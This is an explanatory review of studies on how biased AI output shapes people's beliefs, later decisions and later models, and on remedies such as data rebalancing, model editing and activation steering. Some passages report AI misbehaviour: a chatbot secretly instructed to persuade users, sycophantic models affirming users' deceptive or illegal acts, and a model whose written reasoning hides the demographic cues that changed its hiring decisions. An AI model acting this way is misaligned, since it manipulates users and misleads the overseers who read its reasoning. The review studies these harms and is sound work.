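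This study and Glickman and Sharot's measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Glickman and Sharot's participants made a specific judgement about who looked like a financial manager, and they could treat the pictures they had just seen as evidence about that job. The association between brilliance and men is much more general, so a few pictures of one occupation have less bearing on it.

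A change in people's implicit associations may not change what they do. Wilson and colleagues gave their participants an Implicit Association Test, and on average the participants associated high status more strongly with white people than with the other groups. Yet they chose evenly between the groups when they had no advice, and their test scores did not help predict their choices.

In Sim and colleagues' last experiment, fewer than 5 per cent of participants preferred the pictures that reversed the stereotype. Most wanted pictures that matched the real share of women in an occupation or were closer to an even split. Training an image generator on users' preferences would therefore be unlikely to produce the kind of pictures that reduced bias in these experiments.

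### Whether it matters that people know the source is AI

People might protect themselves by treating claims from an AI with more suspicion. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* with 122 Spanish speakers, who rated their agreement with 40 statements about men and women from 1 to 5. Half were biased statements, such as "Men suppress their feelings", taken from Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search. People had written the other half, which described well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

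In one version of the questionnaire, the researchers told participants that an AI had generated some of the statements. Overall, this notice made no meaningful difference to agreement or response time. The median rating of the biased statements was 3 either way, and the median response times, 2.97 seconds with the notice and 2.93 without it, did not differ significantly.

 

The notice did slow participants by about 0.3 seconds on factual statements written by humans. It did not identify which statements came from an AI, so participants could not tell which ones to discount. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing, but an experiment with such a vague notice cannot establish that. They also did not test whether reading biased statements changes people's views.

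A clearer label also had no effect in a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people*. Messages about public policies were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the labels.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

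The label also mattered in Glickman and Sharot's face task, where people changed their answers more often if they thought an AI, rather than a person, disagreed with them. Knowing that advice comes from an AI therefore doesn't reliably protect people from its influence, and in some settings it makes them more receptive.

### How much a chatbot changes views in ordinary use

Most of these experiments showed people the biased material directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began.

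For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

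Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure based on three questions, covert persuasion had a small effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation.

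The covert arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to make them. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But even among those who did encounter the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

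A hidden slant had more effect when people were already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version made attitudes to social media more favourable, and about 60 per cent of this effect remained three weeks later. The initial effect was a little under half the size of the change in views produced by the open conversation about basic income.

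None of this research concerned race or gender, so the figures of 1 and 21 points can't show precisely how much a chatbot's stereotypes would change attitudes. The covert arguments opposed what participants already believed, whereas a stereotype often fits an existing belief. Basic income rarely comes up in conversations with chatbots, but stereotypes can appear whenever someone asks a chatbot to rank applicants or write a story about a person. However, a story about a male engineer contains no argument and may not persuade anyone.

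The study is most useful as a caution that an effect can be much larger on people who must look at certain pictures or discuss a set topic than on people who use a chatbot as they please. This caution applies less to Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because a screening tool gives its advice on every applicant.

### Why people defer to AI

Vicente and Matute cite research in which people saw algorithms as objective and impartial. In their own first two experiments, participants who considered the AI more accurate also copied more of its errors. Trust may have led them to follow the AI, but they could also have thought it accurate because they had already accepted its wrong answers. The correlation did not appear in the third experiment.

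Following advice also saves effort. Participants could read a coloured "positive" or "negative" label at a glance, while judging the proportion of dark cells took concentration. They copied more of the AI's errors later in the assisted phase than at the start, which suggests that they checked less as they got used to the AI, though tiredness could have had the same effect.

Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued in *Science* in 2023 that the way people use chatbots makes biased answers hard to undo. People usually ask when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to a new belief. An answer satisfies their curiosity, so they pay less attention to later corrections. Chatbots can also sound confident because they leave out the pauses and phrases such as "I think" that reveal a human speaker's doubts. Repetition strengthens beliefs, even false ones that contradict what a person already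 knows.

Kidd and Birhane based this argument on earlier psychology and did not test it on chatbot users. Velez and colleagues' results give only limited support to the point about repetition. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings (the top third) had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their views did not change more. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, which may be too few for repetition to matter.

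Racial stereotypes may affect whom, or what, people trust. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026), in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people tend to see AI as white even when it has no face, voice or name. According to Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, 459 American adults chose a race for six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car, and chose white 72 per cent of the time. When another 465 people could answer in their own words, they gave a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were white, or roughly half of all answers.

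Participants who saw AI as white tended to trust its recommendations more. They may give AI the authority they give white experts, or people who think highly of AI may also picture it as white. Participants also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from white adults or an unspecified group. This result is harder to explain without racial stereotypes. Research on robots is less consistent. According to Scientific American, findings often differ on whether people see robots as having a race at all.

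## How biased output feeds into later decisions and later models

A recruiter who picks up a bias from an AI tool can carry it back into AI systems by writing job adverts, rating chatbots' answers and choosing whom to hire. Developers pretrain models on text and images from the web, some of which now come from AI or from people it has influenced. They can also use people's ratings and conversations in post-training. Hiring decisions limit the evidence available for later decisions and later models, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them.

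### When a loop makes bias grow

Whether a bias grows on its way round depends on how much the AI exaggerates it, how much of it people absorb and how much their other experience corrects it. A simple model combines the three. Let *b* be people's bias, such as the number of percentage points by which they favour men over equally good women. An AI that learns from these people has a bias of *ab*. People then absorb a share *c* of the gap between the AI's bias and their own, which brings theirs to *b* + *c*(*ab* − *b*). Other experience, such as working with capable women, removes a share *k* of the result. After one round, people's bias is

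(1 − *k*)(1 + *c*(*a* − 1))*b*.

Suppose the AI exaggerates people's bias by half (*a* = 1.5) and people absorb a tenth of the gap between their bias and the AI's (*c* = 0.1). If other experience corrects 3 per cent of the bias per round, the bias grows by about 1.9 per cent a round, and a bias of 10 points reaches about 14 after 20 rounds. If other experience corrects 10 per cent, the bias shrinks by 5.5 per cent a round and falls from 10 points to about 3 over the same period. The bias stays constant when the correction is just under 5 per cent per round.

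The loop doesn't increase bias if the AI just repeats people's bias (*a* = 1), and it lowers bias if post-training reduces the AI's bias (*a* < 1). The common claim that bias compounds with each round therefore holds only if the AI exaggerates people's bias and correction is weak.

No published study appears to measure *a*, *c* or *k* for chatbots in everyday use. Glickman and Sharot's face task suggests high values of *a* and *c*, but its participants got no other information, so correction had little chance to work.

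### Retraining on labels and text made by AI

A bias can also grow from one model to the next even if people's own biases stay the same. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when some people tag their photographs by hand, others let a model do it, and a developer collects all the tags to train the next model.

In one example, photographs of women in healthcare do not show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing tags are "nurse". A model that always picks the more likely tag increases the share of "nurse" tags in the data, while a model that samples tags in proportion to their frequency leaves the share unchanged.

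Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how much the bias can grow. Suppose that training adds at most δ percentage points to the bias in the data, that this error does not increase as the data grows, and that people supply a share *h* of the new tags, with the same bias as before. The model's bias then never exceeds the original by more than δ/*h*, however many rounds follow. If *e* is the model's excess bias in the long run, the data contains an excess of (1 − *h*)*e*, because only the model's tags carry it, and training adds δ. Solving *e* = (1 − *h*)*e* + δ gives δ/*h*. If training adds 2 points, the limit is 4 points when people supply half of the new tags and 10 points when they supply a fifth.

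A test on gender showed that this limit helps little when the first model is already badly biased. The test used photographs labelled with an activity and the sex of the person doing it, and focused on activities done mostly by women, such as cooking. People had labelled 70 per cent of these photographs as showing women, but the first model did so for 90 per cent. With δ at 20 points, the limit is above 100 per cent, so no result could exceed it. After 16 rounds, the share had reached 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. Predictions for mostly male activities likewise became more male.

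More human labels therefore slowed the growth but did not stop it. In the version with the most human labels, people had supplied about 60 per cent of the collection by the end. Most of the distortion, however, came before the loop began. The first round of training added 20 points, and the next 16 added 5 to 7.

The loop did little damage where the first model was accurate. In a set of pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share the model labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on data that was mostly text it had generated. When the model sampled its words, the share of toxic sentences was the same after 13 rounds. When a program searched for the most likely text instead, toxicity fell slightly, but the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, more than doubled. Taori and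 Hashimoto did not test the text for racial or gender bias.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested gender bias in text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies the model had written. Depending on the version of the experiment, the model either continued the opening words of a real biography or wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones. The researchers either kept training the same model or went back to an earlier copy each round. Going back to an earlier copy meant that bias could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

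To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies and choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men with how often it was right about women. The table combines the gaps for all 28 professions into one figure, in percentage points, with extra weight given to large gaps.

| Text used for retraining | Model retrained | Gap at the start | Largest gap | Gap after the last round |
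|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued biographies | Same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies | Same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued biographies | Earlier copy | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies | Earlier copy | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | Same model | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

The AI-written text probably widened the gap, because more training on human biographies did not. In the version in the first row, the model initially recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and this difference grew to 43 points. For attorneys, a 20-point difference in favour of men grew to 49 points, but a 4-point difference for surgeons disappeared.

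The final figure in the second row is probably low because the model had begun to guess, and so did equally badly for every group, rather than because it had become fairer. By then it scored 24.6 per cent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias grew before the model's general abilities clearly declined, so a developer who watched only the usual scores could miss it. In the first round on continued biographies, the gap rose by almost 3 points while the knowledge score barely changed. But whether bias grew depended on the measure. On CrowS-Pairs, the sentence-pair test that Yahia and colleagues used, the same model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender rose at first but ended slightly lower than it had started.

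The experiment cannot show how much human text would stop the gap from growing, because no version added new human biographies. The gap still grew with the continued biographies, which were on average almost half human-written, but the human-written parts were openings that the model had already seen. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that comes from repeated training on AI text. That work was about quality, and a mix of human and AI text that protects quality may not keep bias down.

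Neither team tested race, and their models were far smaller than today's leading chatbots, whose developers can also filter the training data. Both teams retrained the AI but kept the human contribution fixed. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, for example, people's labels kept their original bias however long the loop ran. Glickman and Sharot let people change but did not retrain the AI, so the full loop, in which both change, remains untested.

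### Rewarding answers that users like

Developers can train a chatbot on users' ratings just as they do on paid raters' choices. But paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers about their own opinions, work or quarrels. If users give higher ratings to answers that take their side, training on those ratings makes the chatbot more likely to produce such answers. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

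*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deception or something illegal. If people had approved of 40 actions in 100, for example, the models would have approved of about 60.

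The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, yet participants preferred the sycophantic answers and trusted them more. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, because the behaviour that distorts people's judgement also keeps them using the product. The experiments support the link from sycophancy to user preference, but the researchers did not retrain a model on those preferences, so the results do not show that the preferences make later models more sycophantic.

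The *Science* study concerned personal conflicts, so it gives no direct evidence that chatbots endorse users' stereotypes about race and gender, or that this strengthens them. A chatbot that had learned to side with users might still do so. For example, a manager might tell it that he passed over a woman for a sales job because clients find men more convincing, and it might reassure him that he was right. But post-training also teaches chatbots to avoid prejudiced remarks, which discourages agreement when the prejudice is obvious. Users do not necessarily prefer stereotypes either, as Sim and colleagues found with pictures of workers.

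If sycophancy extends to stereotypes, an ordinary audit could miss it. A chatbot that agrees with each user gives sexist answers to sexist users and egalitarian answers to egalitarian ones, so it may look balanced on average or when a researcher asks a neutral question. In the formula, *a* is about 1 for each user, because the chatbot repeats what they already think. The danger would be a smaller *k*, because a person who takes their doubts to an agreeable chatbot instead of a colleague hears fewer objections.

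### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where to send officers. Officers can only discover crimes in places they visit, and the crimes they find become records for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with a mathematical model of two areas and one officer.

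The model is an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which area the crime was in. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. More data does not correct an early chance imbalance, because where the officer gathers data depends on the earlier records.

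If visits uncover a crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the second area ends up with all the patrols in the very long run. If each area began with 100 records and visits uncovered crimes at exactly these rates, the second area would still have only two thirds of the records after about 2.8 million visits. With larger differences, this happens much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it received all of them.

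Including crimes that residents report is a partial remedy, because people can call the police from areas that officers do not patrol. If these reports count as much as crimes that officers discover, and reflect true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of the patrols, which is close to the right share. But there is considerable evidence that reporting rates vary by area and type of crime. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a program used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, it remained prone to the problem even with many reports.

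They also found a way to correct for how often officers visit each area. If officers visit one area on 90 per cent of days and another on 10 per cent, equal crime rates produce nine times as many records in the first. Discarding 90 per cent of the first area's records and 10 per cent of the second's makes the counts equal. With this change, the simulations settled around the true crime rates.

The urn has no information about race, which enters a real system through the records it starts with. In an earlier simulation of PredPol in Oakland, Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that the system would repeatedly send police back to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Both studies used simulations, so they show how the loop could work, not how much it changed arrests in any city.

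### Stereotypes that models invent

Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring has the same structure, because an employer sees how well people perform only after hiring them. Psychologists have used this to explain where some false stereotypes come from. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can come to see differences between identical groups because they stop exploring too soon.

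*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills one job in each of 40 rounds. Each round has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the player learns at once whether the person hired succeeded. The jobs fall into four types according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. For example, doctors are high on both and janitors are low on both. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

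The researchers scored how strongly each player sorted the groups into different job types. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its jobs, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the group's hires in each job type. Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all in one. The score is 2 minus the average entropy, so it is 0 for no segregation and 2 for complete segregation. To make the scores easier to read, the last column shows the share of each group's hires that would be in one job type if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

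| Player | Segregation score | Equivalent share in one job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without step-by-step reasoning | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment does not score zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly by chance.

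This bias can arise without prejudice in the training data. Suppose the player happens to hire a Tufa as the first doctor. Every hire has a 90 per cent chance of success, so the doctor will probably succeed, and a player who repeats what worked will then hire another Tufa. The player never learns that an Aima would have done just as well. A chance failure has the opposite effect. Tech Brew describes a model that, after one unsuccessful doctor, avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and hired its members as janitors instead. Sorting people this way doesn't lower the success rate, so a player told to maximise successful hires has no reason to stop.

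For most of the models, which group got which jobs varied between games about as much as it did for people. This suggests that the models formed new stereotypes each time, since simply associating the invented names with certain jobs would have led to similar assignments in every game. Claude Sonnet 4 without step-by-step reasoning did make much more similar assignments from game to game, so its high score may partly reflect associations with the names or their order.

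Newer and larger models segregated more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times the older Claude 3 Haiku's. Models that did better on a common test of direct questions about stereotypes tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw firmer conclusions from past results, which is useful in many tasks but harmful when the results are mostly luck. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more prone than people to see patterns that were not there, whatever age, gender or level of education the researchers told them to adopt.

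The conclusions were poor even when the groups really differed. In another version, each group had a 90 per cent chance of success in one type of job and between 75 and 85 per cent in the others. After 40 rounds, two models identified the best group for a type of job 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

Other changes to the game support the explanation that the models explored too little. When the chance of success fell to 10 per cent, early choices usually failed, the models tried more groups and segregation decreased. But when the game used GPT-4o's estimates of realistic success rates for each job, GPT-4o's score was still 0.60 or more. In a version about resettling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education reduced segregation by ethnic group more than giving them hair colour and tattoo shape.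 Asking the models to be fair had mixed results, but making diversity part of the goal brought nearly all their scores below the score for random assignment.

Unlike players of the game, real employers have CVs and interviews, and they wait months to learn how a new employee performs. They also often assess each applicant in a separate conversation, so the model cannot learn from earlier hires. The result is more relevant to AI agents that keep a memory and make many similar decisions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. With real groups, a model would also start with associations from its training. A stereotype about Black or female applicants could then determine its first few choices, and because it explores too little, it would see little evidence against the stereotype.

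Differences between employers can help correct hiring bias. An applicant whom one firm underrates can succeed at another, and evidence of that success eventually spreads. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that discrimination varied greatly between firms before language models, and that the same biases could now appear across the whole labour market. It compared hiring biases in models from ten providers and found them correlated. The share of applicants who faced exclusion across the system ranged from 12.2 per cent in the least affected demographic group to 21.7 per cent in the most affected.

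## What reduces bias at each stage

Developers can try to remove a bias from the training data, the ratings or the finished model. Users and lawmakers usually deal with the bias that remains. Each remedy has a drawback, and some have worked in tests much less realistic than the settings where people would rely on them.

### Changing the training data

A developer can rebalance training data by adding examples of a neglected group or removing examples of the others. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers given representative data wrote less biased programs than those given flawed data. Rebalancing suits problems caused by missing examples, such as a face classifier trained on few images of dark-skinned women. Its effect on stereotypes is less predictable. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained without Reddit text, the race scores on two tests moved in opposite directions.

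A more targeted method adds a copy of each sentence with the gender cues swapped. If "he" follows in 80 of 100 sentences about an engineer and "she" in 20, the swapped copies add 80 cases of "she" and 20 of "he". Each pronoun then appears 100 times, so the best prediction is an even split. But the developer has to copy nearly all the sentences to get close to an even split. Adding swapped copies of only a tenth of them lowers the share of "he" from 80 to about 75 per cent.

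*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this method as a baseline, giving a version of GPT-2 extra training on swapped text. The share of gender pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 65.6 to 63.3 per cent. For race, it fell only from 61.6 to 61.4 per cent. The effect may have been small because GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of unswapped text. Repeating all of the pretraining on swapped text might do more, but it would cost far more.

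Swapping also produces some nonsense. A program that exchanges "he" and "she" everywhere will produce sentences about pregnant men and change the sex of historical figures. Race is even harder to swap, because writers signal it through names, dialect, places and history, and few of these have an obvious counterpart.

### Changing who rates the answers

If raters share a bias, a developer can recruit others who do not share it, but the benefit is limited when a single reward model learns from everyone's choices.

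Suppose 5 per cent of raters speak African American English and choose an answer in that dialect 80 per cent of the time, while the other raters choose the mainstream version 65 per cent of the time. The mainstream version then wins 63 per cent of comparisons. If the chatbot was equally likely to use either version before training and the penalty weight is 0.1, ideal training would make it write mainstream English in more than 99 per cent of its answers. If the developer raises the share of dialect speakers to 20 per cent, the mainstream version still wins 56 per cent of comparisons, and the chatbot uses it in 92 per cent of answers.

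Alternatively, the reward model can predict how each rater, or each group of raters, would choose, instead of giving each answer a single score. The developer can then see when one group strongly prefers an answer that another mildly dislikes. In such cases, the chatbot might offer both versions, follow the user's stated preference or avoid answers that any group strongly rejects. The developer can still have it follow the majority, but must choose to do so deliberately.

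This requires raters to disclose their backgrounds, and it requires more ratings because each group needs enough of them for a reliable prediction. It can also create a new stereotype if the chatbot guesses a user's race and answers accordingly. Mire, Li and their colleagues measured the problem in reward models but did not test this remedy, so their studies don't show how much it would improve a finished chatbot.

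### Editing stored associations

Xu and colleagues' own method changes a small part of a finished model. They trained helper networks to calculate adjustments to the model's internal numbers in one to three of its later layers. They trained these networks on sentence pairs such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys".

The training had two aims. One was to make the model give both sentences the same probability. The other was to leave unchanged the probability of a meaningless sentence, "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", so that the edit would not damage the model's grasp of language. The penalty to minimise was

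*D*(stereotype, opposite) + *D*(opposite, stereotype) + λ × *D*(nonsense before, nonsense after),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and λ sets how much protecting the language matters.

The researchers tested the edited models on 1,292 sentences with descriptive words that were absent from the helpers' training data. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotype; the target is 50 per cent. The last two columns show the change in the model's language score, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the model preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

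| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after | Language score, gender | Language score, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6% | 49.4% | 61.6% | 56.3% | −8.8 points | −5.1 points |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3% | 48.6% | 64.2% | 55.9% | −4.8 points | −4.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 46.2% | 65.0% | 51.5% | −8.8 points | −8.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 49.2% | 65.0% | 53.5% | −13.4 points | −11.8 points |

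In seven of these eight comparisons, the edited model came closer to 50 per cent than it did with any of the older methods tested, often by a wide margin. The exception was race in Mistral, where an older method based on prompting reached 50.5 per cent but cut the language score by 29 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that editing has little or no effect on general ability, and most of the changes on three standard tests were small. The largest was a fall from 70.0 to 65.2 per cent for Llama on a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama's language score on gender fell further, as the model chose a meaningless sentence in 18 per cent of comparisons after editing, up from 4 per cent before. The prompting method cut that score even more, by 40 points, and the model still chose the stereotype 65 per cent of the time.

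A score of 50 per cent can also hide bias. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly opposes it in the other half gets a perfect result. The test does not show how the model would rank applicants, either.

### Removing the signal for race and gender

In their hiring audit, Karvonen and Marks changed the names on real résumés to suggest race and gender. They also tested a remedy for bias and compared it with the simplest one available, telling the model not to discriminate. The four instructions they tried, one of which came from earlier research, ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

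The instructions worked with simple prompts, where four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in the share of candidates they would interview. The researchers then added the name, location and culture of a real company, Meta, while keeping the same instructions. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they had to answer only yes or no. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

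The researchers deleted "people from all backgrounds" and all similar phrases from Meta's description of itself, since these might have prompted the models to favour minorities, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

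Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect discrimination either. In one test, Claude changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks's remedy works on activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a résumé, a program moves its activations to the midpoint along each direction:

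*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint. If white candidates average 4 along the race direction and Black candidates average −2, the program sets every candidate's value along that direction to the midpoint, 1. It doesn't change the parts of the activation at right angles to that direction, which should include most information about skills and experience.

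The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the résumé had no name that suggested race but listed membership in an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Many employers delete names to try to prevent discrimination, but a model can still infer race from a college.

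The cost varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder version of the edit set the race and gender signals to zero instead of to the midpoint, and the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. In settings without bias, the final version changed the overall share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

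This is the strongest evidence for any of the technical remedies, because the researchers measured decisions and used prompts unlike the texts from which they had calculated the directions. But it covers only two races and two genders, and the prompts typically had no detailed job description. An employer that rents a commercial chatbot cannot make the edit, since only the developer can access the activations. A developer also could not leave the edit on for every task, because the right answer to a medical question sometimes depends on the patient's sex.

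### Which proportions to aim for

Swapping pronouns and BiasEdit both aim for equal probabilities, but other targets are possible. Suppose again that a fifth of a country's engineers are women, and a chatbot writes 100 stories about engineers.

| Target | Women in 100 stories | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Real proportions | 20 | People who think the workforce reflects past exclusion |
| Equal proportions | 50 | People who want an accurate picture of the profession |
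| Counter-stereotype | 80, for example | Both of these groups, and most users |

A developer who uses real proportions still has to choose a country and a year, and decide whether to count everyone in the profession or only recent graduates. The figures also describe the past, so they will overstate the share of men in a profession where the share of women is rising quickly.

An image generator can show equal numbers of women and men in every job without using employment statistics. But its pictures would mislead a student who wanted to know how many women she would work with, and they would show too few women in some jobs. For example, 56 per cent of American financial managers are women, according to statistics cited by Glickman and Sharot. Gemini applied a rule about variety without regard to context, and produced the historical pictures that the 2025 executive order condemned.

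Counter-stereotypical pictures weakened implicit bias in the experiments by Sim and colleagues, although hardly any participants preferred them. A chatbot that always reversed stereotypes would also be as inaccurate as one that always confirmed them. Counter-stereotypes make more sense in a school campaign, where the audience knows their purpose, than as an undisclosed default in a chatbot.

None of these targets suits a decision about one applicant. For such decisions, Karvonen and Marks aimed for counterfactual fairness, which means the answer stays the same when the applicant's name changes.

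### Warning the people who use the tool

Some bias will remain after these measures, so users may need to protect themselves. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people, using the same medical task and consistently biased AI from their earlier work. Participants judged 60 tissue samples with the AI's advice and then another 25 alone.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. Both statements describe the same error rate, rounded from 16.7 per cent. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but had no help from the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got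 wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate because they combine two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants were told | People | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
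| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI in either phase | 78 | 4% | 6% |

It is a reasonable guess that stressing the AI's error rate works better than stressing its accuracy. Only the "20 per cent wrong" group did significantly better than people who were told neither, and only in the second half of the assisted phase, when uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more. The two groups who read the same fact in different words did not differ significantly from each other.

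The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned users made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone, though the task was easy and about 85 per cent of the warned users reported noticing that the AI made mistakes. They also estimated its error rate at 20 per cent, close to the truth, so knowing roughly how often an adviser is wrong is evidently not enough to recognise which advice to reject.

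The warning may have had more effect after the AI was turned off. Warned participants then had an error rate of 15 per cent, which was not significantly higher than the 6 per cent among people who had never used the AI, whereas unwarned participants had a rate of 24 per cent. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the bias people retained after using the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in that phase either. The second experiment supports their conclusion better than the third does.

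Warnings also did not stop the bias from spreading to ambiguous samples. In the first two experiments, when samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants who had been warned leaned towards the AI's error about as often as those who had not.

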